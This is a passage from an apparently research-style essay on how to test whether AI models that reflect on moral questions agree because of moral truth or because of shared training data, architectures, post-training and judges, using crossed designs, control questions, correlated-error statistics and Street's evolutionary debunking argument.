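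Other models have also been trained on historical text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-weight model trained on text from before 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918, and mentions Ranke-4B, a set of 4-billion-weight models whose training text ends at different dates between 1913 and 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese trained on pre-modern works, which are further from today's web in both language and time.

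Agreement among AI systems could be much more impressive if they were trained on different text. Suppose talkie starts out disapproving of married women who take paid work when their husbands can support them, and comes to approve after long reflection. It would have reached the modern view without reading about most of the arguments and events that made that view popular. This would still be weaker evidence than it sounds, because writers such as Mary Wollstonecraft and John Stuart Mill had defended women's rights long before 1931. A tester should search the training text for the conclusion before treating it as a discovery.

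None of these models can reflect well yet. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used short, structured tasks in a psychology experiment with talkie, partly because talkie is less able than leading models to stay coherent in a long conversation. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a model at the level of GPT-3. They estimated that enough old text exists to train one at the level of GPT-3.5, which is similar to the original ChatGPT and still weak by today's standards.

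Modern influences can also reach models trained on old text. Levine and colleagues filtered out later documents, but talkie can still give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its post-training also used modern AI, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 taking part in practice conversations with it. After this process, an earlier version answered in lists, as modern chatbots often do, so it could have picked up modern moral attitudes too. Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, in which every training response could contain only words from the historical sources. This excludes modern vocabulary but not necessarily modern attitudes, which can be expressed in old words.

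### Starting values and ways of reflecting

The values instilled in post-training are the easiest thing to vary in a capable system. A tester could train some copies of one pretrained model to defend utilitarian views, others to defend Kantian views, and others to defend the views of a religious tradition. This would also provide the different starting points that moral convergence requires.

If the copies converge after reflecting on their new values, developers' values are unlikely to be the reason, but pretraining could be. The new values may be superficial, and a long conversation may be enough to return the copies to the views in the pretraining text. A tester can check this by having a control group of copies spend the same amount of time restating their views without examining them. If the control group drifts to the same conclusion, reflection didn't cause the change.

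The tester can also vary how the reflectors reason. Some could begin with principles and others with particular cases, and some could read the arguments for a view before those against it. They could also work in different languages or for different lengths of time. This is much easier than training new models, so there is little reason to skip it. If the reflectors agree under only one set of instructions, the agreement probably comes from those instructions. The test can't rule out the influence of training, though, since anything the reflectors learned there could make them agree under every set.

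### A crossed design

Comparing models from different developers doesn't separate the effects of overlapping training text, similar post-training and similar architectures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that the models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Any of these similarities could have caused the correlations.

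In a crossed design, the tester trains every architecture on every corpus. With three architectures, three corpora and two random seeds for each combination, there are 18 reflectors and 153 pairs to compare. The reflectors share both architecture and corpus in 9 pairs, only the architecture in 36, only the corpus in 36, and neither in 72.

Suppose the reflectors answer each moral question with "wrong", "permissible" or "it depends", and that pairs agree at these invented rates:

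| | Same corpus | Different corpora |
|---|---|---|
| **Same architecture** | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| **Different architectures** | 0.70 | 0.45 |

If all three answers were equally likely and the reflectors picked at random, they would agree 0.33 of the time.

Changing the architecture lowers agreement by 0.20 when the reflectors share a corpus (0.90 − 0.70) and by 0.15 when they don't (0.60 − 0.45). These gaps estimate how much a shared architecture contributes. Changing the corpus lowers agreement by 0.30 when the reflectors share an architecture (0.90 − 0.60) and by 0.25 when they don't (0.70 − 0.45), so the corpus matters more in this example. Sharing both raises agreement by 0.45, which is 0.05 more than the sum of their separate effects (0.15 + 0.25), so the two causes slightly strengthen each other. Even then, agreement is 0.10 short of perfect because of random seeds and inconsistent answers.

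All four cells are necessary. A tester who compared only pairs that share everything with pairs that share nothing would see agreement fall from 0.90 to 0.45 but could not tell which change caused the drop.

Reflectors with neither factor in common still agree 0.12 more often than chance. That 0.12 includes the effect of everything the tester didn't vary, so it doesn't measure how much agreement comes from moral truth. All 18 reflectors might have learned by gradient descent, had post-training as helpful assistants, and read the same prompt. They might also have settled on rules that any cooperating agents would need. And the tester may have varied a factor only partly. If the architectures are a transformer and a hybrid that keeps some attention, the gap of 0.15 will underestimate what architecture contributes, and some of architecture's effect will be left in the 0.12.

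The figure for chance agreement may be wrong too. Suppose every reflector answers "wrong" 60% of the time, whatever the question, and gives each of the other two answers 20% of the time. Two reflectors would then agree by chance 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44 of the time, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.45. The tester can estimate this rate by pairing one reflector's answers with another's answers to different questions, much as null calibration does for representations. Balancing the questions also helps, because a general tendency to condemn then can't produce agreement on all of them.

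There is a real counterpart to the leftover 0.12, and truth can't explain it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and asked how often the two gave the same wrong answer. Random choices would match 0.127 of the time, but the real average was 0.423. A statistical model of these rates gave the following results:

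- Coming from the same company added 0.066.
- Having the same base architecture added 0.076.
- A pair of average accuracy with neither in common still agreed about 0.40 of the time, or 0.27 more than chance.

The models agreed on wrong answers, so their agreement didn't come from finding the truth, except perhaps where the answer key was mistaken. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others. This is also a problem in ethics, where a bad argument can attract many different reasoners. The models were also less varied than a tester would like, since most were probably transformers trained on similar text.

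More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. When both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement was about 0.05 higher. So replacing old reflectors with better ones may make their agreement less independent, even if it improves their reasoning.

### Predictions to fix in advance

Some changes to training are already known to make networks less alike inside. In Ziyin and Chuang's proof, for example, weight decay and transformed labels both break the alignment that the optimizer would otherwise produce. A tester can turn such a result into a prediction about moral verdicts:

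1. Choose a change that should weaken the suspected bias, and write down how far agreement should fall if that bias is the cause. An illustrative prediction is that it will fall from 0.80 to below 0.70 on unfamiliar questions.
2. Train some pairs of reflectors that match in this respect and some that differ, keeping everything else the same.
3. Check with a calibrated similarity score that the representations of the differing pairs really did move apart.
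4. Compare the moral verdicts.

If the representations diverge and agreement falls as predicted, the result supports the shared-bias explanation, provided the altered reflectors still reason equally well. If the representations diverge but agreement holds, that particular bias was probably not producing the agreement. If the representations do not diverge, the manipulation has failed and the verdicts are not evidence either way.

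It is important to make predictions before seeing the results, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. A tester who hopes that agreement reflects moral truth can blame a fall in agreement on damaged reasoning, and a sceptic can dismiss stable agreement by saying that the change to the learners was too small. Both excuses are harder to make if the tester tries the change at two strengths and predicts that the stronger one will have the larger effect.

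These predictions are rather speculative, because nobody knows how strongly weight decay affects a large model's moral verdicts. The tester should probably try several manipulations and not rely heavily on any one.

### Hidden relatives

Climate scientists had this problem before AI researchers did. They often average the projections of many climate models. Research centres borrow code from each other and build new models out of old ones, so agreement among the models should add less confidence than it would if they were independent. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models by the patterns of temperature and rainfall they simulated. They found strong similarities among models from the same institution, models with versions of the same atmospheric component, and successive versions of one model.

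The later study *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* found that most models in the next generation were closely tied to their predecessors, and that some also shared ideas and code with other models. More recently, Kuma and colleagues traced the code behind 167 climate models. As Eos explains, a study that gives every model equal weight can over-represent the code that many of them share.

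AI systems can be related through their training data as well as their code. NVIDIA previously released a dataset that includes multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios, built from two earlier collections of human moral judgments. To train Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA took some of these questions and used Qwen3, a transformer from another developer, to write out the reasoning. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has an unusual architecture, therefore learned moral reasoning from a conventional model. *EngGPT2* (2026) and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) both list the earlier NVIDIA dataset among their models' training data. The developers call these two models "sovereign", which suggests independence, but all three models may have been trained on some of the same moral questions.

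Sometimes the only sign that two models are related is how closely their answers match. Kim and colleagues noticed that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Random wrong answers would match a third of the time. They knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

A tester should therefore draw two family trees, one from the developers' documents and one from the models' outputs. The second tree should be based on mistakes and odd habits, because two unrelated reflectors can agree simply because both are right. If the reflectors group by the model that wrote their training data rather than by the architecture or corpus the tester chose, hidden ancestry is probably affecting their outputs.

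### Noise, selection and shared instruments

Weak learners can cause the opposite error by making a shared bias seem to disappear. Suppose a new type of reflector has settled answers that match the old type's 90% of the time, but is so weak that it answers at random on half of its attempts. With three possible answers, agreement between the two types falls to 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.33, or about 0.62. The tester might conclude that the new architecture had removed a large bias when it had only added noise. The tester can detect this by asking each question twice. The weak reflector would match its own earlier answer only half the time, whereas a strong reflector with a different bias would disagree with the old type but repeat its own answers.

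The same caution applies to models trained on old text. Levine and colleagues found that machine transcription errors greatly reduce how much a model learns from each document. On standard tests, talkie scores below its modern twin, and filtering out questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. If talkie and its twin disagree about ethics, poor transcription and weaker knowledge could be part of the reason, as well as the views of the period. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date.

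Removing reflectors with strange answers creates agreement artificially. If six of ten reflectors answer "wrong" and four answer "permissible", 47% of the pairs agree. If the tester excludes two of the four for confused reasoning, this rises to 57% without any reflector changing its answer. Climate scientists can justify dropping a poor model by comparing it with recorded weather, but nobody has an equivalent record for ethics. The signs of this failure are exclusions that mostly affect one side and exclusion rules that the tester wrote after seeing the verdicts.

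Selecting among one reflector's answers can have the same effect. Yakura and colleagues asked talkie and GPT-5.5 to complete each moral statement many times, then kept one completion that was, among other things, coherent, concise and understandable in present-day words. They favoured the position each model took most often. This suited their purpose of giving people a fixed answer to guess. In a test of convergence, such selection would hide a model's uncertainty and might remove the reasons that sound strangest to modern readers.

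The test itself can also cause answers to correlate. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Answers drawn independently from one model showed no such pattern, but a pattern appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond general skill was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mainly from one small model. When Ali rotated the options, the preference followed the letter and not the content. A tester can likewise rotate "wrong" and "permissible", and should write several prompts instead of one.

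A shared judge is harder to avoid, because someone has to turn long moral essays into verdicts, and testers will often use another AI system for this. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marks a mistake as correct if it makes that mistake too. Similarly, a judge that leans towards "wrong" might read every reflector's undecided essays as condemnations. To detect this, the tester should have a second, unrelated judge and several people classify a sample of the same essays.

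### Humans as a comparison group

People and deep networks learn very differently. People have bodies and relationships, and they form moral views from far less text. In the crossed design, they are something like another architecture with an overlapping corpus. But they aren't independent of the reflectors, which learned from what people wrote. If people and AI systems agree after reflection, that human text may fully explain the agreement.

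Disagreement between the AI systems and the human group is more informative. If the AI systems converge on a view that few people hold, and people who reflect under the same conditions don't move towards it, shared human opinion is a poor explanation for the convergence. The remaining explanations are an insight that people miss, a bias of deep networks, and the values of developers. Comparison with the human group can't distinguish between these.

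People also show how much disagreement normally remains among those who share a culture. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett which found that AI systems' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. If reflectors also agree much more than people who have read similar books, something besides culture is probably making them agree, though it could be better reasoning rather than shared inductive biases.

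For a fair comparison, people need the same questions and plenty of time, and they shouldn't talk to each other or to the AI systems beforehand. Even a short conversation with an AI system can change people's answers. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 121 people talked with talkie and guessed its moral opinions in sessions that typically lasted about 22 minutes. Their average rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Many people have spent much longer with chatbots, so the tester should ask about past use.

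### What nobody can vary

Every reflector has to understand the question and explain its answer, so it must depend to some extent on human language. A model trained only on Classical Chinese would learn from different books, but people wrote those books too, and they also feared death and cared for children. If all human languages make the same moral distinctions easy to express and others awkward, varying the corpus won't reveal it. Training on synthetic text doesn't solve this either, because the models that write it learned from people.

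Developers also influence which learners exist, because they keep only the designs that give useful and understandable answers. A learner that reasoned well about ethics in a way nobody could follow would probably never be included in the test.

Finally, every reflector has limited time and memory. An action may affect billions of lives over thousands of years, and no system can trace all of those effects, so each has to simplify. Quite different learners could settle on the same rule, such as giving little weight to very remote consequences, because they lack the time or memory to apply any other.

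## Adding control questions and counting independent reflectors

Some shared causes remain no matter how many learners a tester trains. But the tester can measure how much agreement these causes produce by giving the same reflectors control questions under the same instructions as the moral questions.

| Control | Example | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer question | A point of law that a statute settles | How often the reflectors make the same mistake |
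| No-answer question | Pick a number from 1 to 100 | How far they agree when truth can play no part |
| Planted code | Work out an invented society's rules from examples | Whether they all settle on a simpler rule than the real one |

A planted code is an artificial rule system for which the tester has fixed the correct verdict on every case in advance.

### Questions with known answers

Good reasoners should agree on correct answers, so agreement on wrong answers is more informative. Kim and colleagues repeated their study of shared errors with 71 models and 14,042 questions that each had three wrong options. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had picked wrong options at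 random, the most popular one would have received about 23% of their answers. Its actual share varied across the questions, spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%.

Raw agreement rises with accuracy even if models are independent. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) corrects for this with a score called CAPA. Like kappa, CAPA divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. To measure observed agreement, the paper multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the products, and averages over all questions. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the real pair would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the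 wrong options. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. By chance, both would be right 64% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), which makes 65.3%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28.

With this score, Goel and colleagues found the same trend as Kim and colleagues, with more capable models making more similar mistakes.

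All of this depends on a correct answer key. If the key had a few mistakes, ten perfect reflectors would all lose points on the same questions and would seem to share every error. This may have affected another experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For a typical pair of models, the gaps between their ratings and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65. But if the human rated one résumé too harshly, every model would look too generous on it. A tester also shouldn't use majority opinion as the key for moral questions, because if the majority were wrong, reflectors that all reached the right answer would seem to share a bias.

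### Questions with no answer

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on questions with no correct answer. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", generally eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses.

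Some of these answers are common among people too, but the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare. Word frequency doesn't explain this concentration. If the models had chosen among the answers given in proportion to how common the words are, the favourite would have averaged 12% of the answers, but it averaged 63%. Models that avoided the favourite often had the same second choice. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup. Agreement was much weaker in the category closest to ethics, where the most popular virtue, honesty, made up only 23% of the answers.

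A tester should count agreement within a model separately from agreement between models, as experiments with random numbers show. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked one model for a random number from 1 to 100, and it gave 42 in 78% of its answers. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of its answers. Five other model families favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. Ten copies of one model would therefore look almost unanimous, even though ten different models might not agree at all. Agreement also depends on the range. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), 7 was the most common choice from 1 to 10 in 28 of 33 test conditions, but no number dominated in the same way from 1 to 100.

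Longer answers are harder to compare. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They converted each response into a vector and measured the cosine similarity between vectors. Responses from different models to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, while responses to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

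Two answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary even if they express different ideas, so answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas and found similarity scores of about 0.7. Some real convergence remained, since the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did. In a new sample, 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river, but people have used that metaphor for thousands of years, and neither study has a human comparison group. One-word answers make better controls because they avoid the problem of measuring similarity.

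Much of this agreement seems to come from post-training. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* compared 15 pretrained models with their post-trained versions, and all 15 chose numbers less evenly after post-training. Parikh examined intermediate versions of openly released models and found that training on example answers moved them towards the common choices more than any other step, and that lightly post-trained models differed most from the rest. If architecture alone were responsible, the pretrained versions should already agree as much as the post-trained ones.

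Reflectors should answer the no-answer questions after the same kind of reflection as the moral ones, because reflection can raise or lower agreement. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) had copies of a model play a game in which the best strategy for one player is to choose between two actions at random, with equal chances. Copies that followed this strategy would match half the time. In one version of the game, copies of Qwen3.8 27B matched 77% of the time when they answered immediately, 99% when they reasoned first, and 50% when they had a tool for making random choices. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), different models matched 9% of the time when the aim was simply to give a different answer from the others, and 4% when each model listed the valid answers and then picked one at random.

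"Name a tree" is also a poor match for a moral question, since an obvious answer is as good as any other. A closer match would be a dilemma with no moral difference between the options. For example, a rescuer can save only one of two strangers, who differ only in their invented names, Velm and Tosk. The reflector has to choose one and give reasons. If nine of ten reflectors choose Velm, something other than moral truth made them agree. A tester could also ask them to rank five invented symbols by importance. Two random rankings would be identical only once in 120 tries, so a shared preference would be easy to see. The tester should generate new names and symbols for each question and shuffle their order, since reflectors might prefer whatever comes first.

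### Planted codes

Suppose an invented island has a code about borrowing boats. Cases vary in whether the borrower asked the owner, whether the boat is red, and whether it is night, which makes eight combinations. Under a simple version of the code, borrowing is wrong if the borrower didn't ask. A complex version is the same, except that the verdicts are reversed for red boats at night.

| Case | Simple code | Complex code |
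|---|---|---|
| Any other boat or time, borrower asked | Permitted | Permitted |
| Any other boat or time, borrower didn't ask | Wrong | Wrong |
| Red boat at night, borrower asked | Permitted | Wrong |
| Red boat at night, borrower didn't ask | Wrong | Permitted |

The tester shows the reflectors the six combinations on which the codes agree, then asks about red boats at night. Most people would extend the simple rule, and the reflectors probably would too. But the tester has invented many islands, and on half of them the complex code is the real one. Because the reflectors see the same six combinations either way, they can agree on every island and still be right on only half. Their agreement then gives the tester no evidence about which code is correct.

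Planted codes therefore allow a direct test of truth-tracking, which ethics doesn't, because on the island the tester can change the truth at will.

When the examples leave the answer open, extending the simple rule only reveals the preference and isn't a mistake in reasoning. To see whether the preference can override evidence, the tester should run a second version with examples of all eight combinations, scattered among irrelevant details such as names and weather, and then ask about new red boats. These examples contradict the simple rule, so a reflector that still follows it has ignored them.

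The tester can repeat this with codes of increasing complexity. Suppose that accuracy on the cases where the two codes differ falls from 95% to 40% as the real code grows from one condition to four, while agreement between reflectors stays near 90%. The reflectors must be converging on the same wrong rule. If agreement falls along with accuracy, they are more likely making unrelated errors.

How simple a code is depends on the language used to describe it, so the tester should vary the language too. Some reflectors could learn a new word, "sarn", for a red boat at night, which makes the complex code much shorter to state. If they then prefer the complex code, their preference depends on the available words. If they still prefer the simple code, their preference probably has another source. People and other kinds of learners might share even a stable preference, so the tester should give them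 the same codes to check whether it is specific to deep learning.

### Rules for writing the controls

Reflectors share more errors when some questions are much harder than others, so the controls should be about as hard as the moral questions. Nobody can measure a moral question's difficulty by its error rate, but the tester can match the controls to the moral questions on how often reflectors change their minds and how often they give different answers when asked twice. Keeping only the controls that most reflectors fail would be a mistake, because that selects for shared errors.

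A logic puzzle and an essay on animal farming may trigger different habits learned in post-training, so the controls should use the same format, length and moral vocabulary as the real questions. The reflectors shouldn't be told which questions are controls.

If a control question and its answer are online, the reflectors may all have memorized the answer, or the same mistake, from their training data. The tester should write new questions, keep them private, and replace them for each new generation of reflectors.

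The tester should fix predictions in advance for the control questions too, because the results can be surprising. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) registered the prediction that AI judges from the same model family would share more errors than judges from different families. One of their datasets supported this, and another showed the reverse.

### Programs written to the same specification

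Software engineers tested whether people working separately make independent mistakes long before AI researchers did. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program. A computer then runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), 27 programmers at two universities worked from one specification for a missile-defence program, without communicating. Each program had to pass 200 test cases and was then run on a million random ones. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports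 that the programs were extremely reliable individually, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The 1986 paper, as quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle, rejects independence at the 99% confidence level for this particular problem.

A few types of fault caused most of the joint failures, many of them in difficult geometric calculations. The programmers could fail together without copying each other because the hard parts of the task were hard for everyone.

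Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI systems, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 test cases. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from particularly hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. These parts are much like a planted code, because a correct output exists but the text can naturally be misread. The specification and the original experiment are also decades old, so the models may have learned about them in training.

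Voting still cut failures by about two thirds, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. So correlated reflectors can be worth consulting, as long as nobody counts them as independent.

### Condorcet's theorem and the effective number

The mathematical case for trusting a majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose n people vote on a yes-or-no question, n is odd, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

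P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. If p is 0.7, three voters give a correct majority 78% of the time and eleven do so 92% of the time. As the group grows, P approaches 1. But if p is 0.4, eleven voters are right only 25% of the time, and larger groups do even worse. Condorcet's theorem therefore needs two conditions that nobody has established for reflectors in ethics, namely that each is right more often than not and that their errors are independent.

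Moderate dependence doesn't make voting useless. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers built on the same AI model, which violates independence, and their majority vote was still more accurate than any of the three.

To see how much dependence costs, we can give each reflector a 1 on questions it gets wrong and a 0 on the others. Let r be the average correlation between these scores over all pairs of reflectors. For two reflectors with the same error rate e,

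r = [P(both wrong) − e²] / [e(1 − e)]

If two systems are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 4%. If both are actually wrong on 12%, the correlation between their errors, r, is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.5.

The average score of n reflectors has a variance of

e(1 − e)/n × [1 + (n − 1)r]

With m independent reflectors, the variance would be e(1 − e)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of reflectors:

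m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

| Reflectors | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Upper limit (1/r) | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

With r = 0.6, the ten reflectors that split nine to one on animal farming count as fewer than two independent ones, and adding ninety more would barely help. Suppose each has a 60% chance of being right. A vote for "wrong" then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the votes were independent, a margin of eight would multiply the odds by 1.5⁸, or about 26, and raise a 50% probability to 96%. Multiplying the margin by m/n roughly corrects for the lack of independence. The probability then rises to only about 85% at r = 0.1, and to about 62% at r = 0.6.

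### How large the correlation is

The table lists recent measurements. The judges are AI models that classify sentences or choose the better of two answers, so a tester can mark each judgment right or wrong.

| Judges | Task | r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models from 7 families (Kohli) | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| The same 9, reasoning first (Kohli) | Same | 0.46 | 1.9 |
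| 5 small open models, each with 2 prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | Which answer is better? | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | Same | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same 3 (Hossain and colleagues) | Preferences about safety | 0.60 | 1.4 |

The first two rows are from Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason first made their errors more alike and the majority less accurate, which suggests that a test built on long reflection may have the same problem. Ten human answers drawn at random for each item would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent answers, depending on the dataset.

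In Hossain and colleagues' study, judges from different leading developers shared about as many errors as judges from the same developer. Correcting for how hard the weaker models found each item barely changed this. Pairs of one leading model and one small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. A tester could therefore raise the effective number of independent reflectors by adding weak ones, but more independence isn't always worth the loss of accuracy. A majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven.

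The 0.56 may be too high. Those three models were right on about 92% of 400 items, so each made only about 32 errors, and the 95% interval for r runs from 0.42 to 0.68. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate r. If the key were wrong on 3% of the items, three independent models with this measured accuracy would have an r of about 0.32. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the key had little effect, but they checked this for the ten weaker judges, which make so many real errors that a few false ones hardly matter.

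### When the effective number misleads

The formula describes how much an average varies, not how often a majority is right. In each of two invented sets of questions, reflectors err independently of each other once we know how hard a question is.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 50% of the set, 5% error rate | 80% of the set, 15% error rate |
| Harder questions | 50% of the set, 45% error rate | 20% of the set, 65% error rate |
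| Average error rate | 25% | 25% |
| r | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Effective number of ten reflectors | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Accuracy of a very large majority | Nearly 100% | About 80% |

In Set A, each reflector is right more often than not even on the harder questions, so a large enough majority gets nearly everything right. In Set B, the harder questions mislead most reflectors, so adding more reflectors makes a wrong majority more likely. Since r is the same in both sets, a tester also needs to count how often a large majority is confidently wrong, and to ask whether the moral question being tested is likely to mislead most reflectors.

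r can fall even when the judges' verdicts are getting worse. Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answer on items where judges with a strong preference for one answer position already favoured the other response. After they did this to 20% of the items, the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the majority was wrong more often.

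A single r can also average over differences in how strongly errors are correlated. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models panels whose errors can be more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones. A tester should therefore calculate r separately for control cases where the correct verdict is "wrong" and where it is "permissible". Reflectors might share a tendency to condemn harmless acts but have unrelated reasons for excusing harmful ones.

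### Does the correlation carry over to ethics?

The main objection is that a tester can measure r only where someone can check the answers, and r may be different in ethics.

On moral questions, r could well be higher, because training doesn't correct shared moral errors as it does factual ones. It could also be lower, since developers instil somewhat different values and a disputed moral question may have no single mistake that models tend to make. Even among checkable tasks, r varies. From the general task to the safety task, it rose from 0.56 to 0.60 for the three models from different developers but fell from 0.42 to 0.32 for three Gemini models. Several comparisons could reduce this uncertainty.

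**Known answers in normative fields.** Law is about what people may and must do, and many legal questions have a settled answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. So shared mistakes aren't limited to science and arithmetic. But nothing settles a moral question the way a statute settles a legal one, so a tester should use a range of fields, from mathematics to law to the interpretation of ambiguous rules. If r is stable across these fields, it is more reasonable to assume a similar value in ethics.

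A tester can check whether a moral argument is logically valid, whether a reflector has misreported a fact about animal pain, and whether two of its verdicts contradict each other. These errors appear in the same essays as the verdicts. If nine reflectors reach the verdict "wrong" through the same invalid step, the tester has found a shared error without knowing whether the verdict is correct.

Planted codes written in moral language can match the subject and wording of the real questions and still have a correct answer. But they can't reproduce what the reflectors already believe about real farms and promises, so the tester should compare codes that fit common moral opinion with codes that go against it.

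Ten reflectors make 45 pairs. For each pair, the tester can calculate the correlation of errors on known-answer questions, the agreement on no-answer questions, and the agreement on moral questions. If the pairs that share the most errors also agree most about ethics, the same causes probably produce both. This comparison doesn't require an answer key for the moral questions, but it would miss a bias that all ten reflectors share equally, because such a bias raises agreement by the same amount in every pair.

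None of these comparisons gives the value of r for ethics directly, so a tester should report the result for several plausible values. For ten reflectors, the effective number is about 3.6 if r is 0.2 and 1.6 if r is 0.6.

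## Whether a shared bias discredits the conclusion

Suppose the control questions show that nine reflectors condemned painless animal farming because they share an inductive bias. Their conclusion could still be true, just as a reflector that answered "wrong" to every question would be right about murder. But if the bias would have produced the nine-to-one result whatever the moral truth, that result is no evidence about farming. Someone who thought it 40% likely that such farming is wrong, and went up to 70% after seeing the result, should go back to 40% and no lower. People can still judge the arguments in the reflectors' essays on their merits.

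Some philosophers would go further and say that judgments with this kind of history are probably mistaken. Others would say that a bias can lead a learner to the truth, or even that the structure behind the bias helps make moral claims true.

### Street's dilemma, with training in place of evolution

The best-known argument for the harsher view is about people. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) starts from the premise that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Ancestors who thought they had reason to protect their children left more descendants than any who thought they had reason to attack them. If people had evolved to be more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, our considered moral views would probably be very different. Street argues against realists, who believe that some things are good or bad independently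 of what anyone values. Realists have to say how natural selection is related to those independent truths, and Street argues that both possible answers fail.

If there is no relation, selection pushed human values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Some of our values might be correct, but only by extraordinary luck.

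The realist could instead say that selection favoured true moral judgments because they helped people survive. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival hypothesis that the judgments helped because of the behaviour they led to. Parents who thought they should care for their children did so, and more of the children lived. The rival hypothesis doesn't require independent moral truths, and it makes clear where the advantage came from. It also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group.

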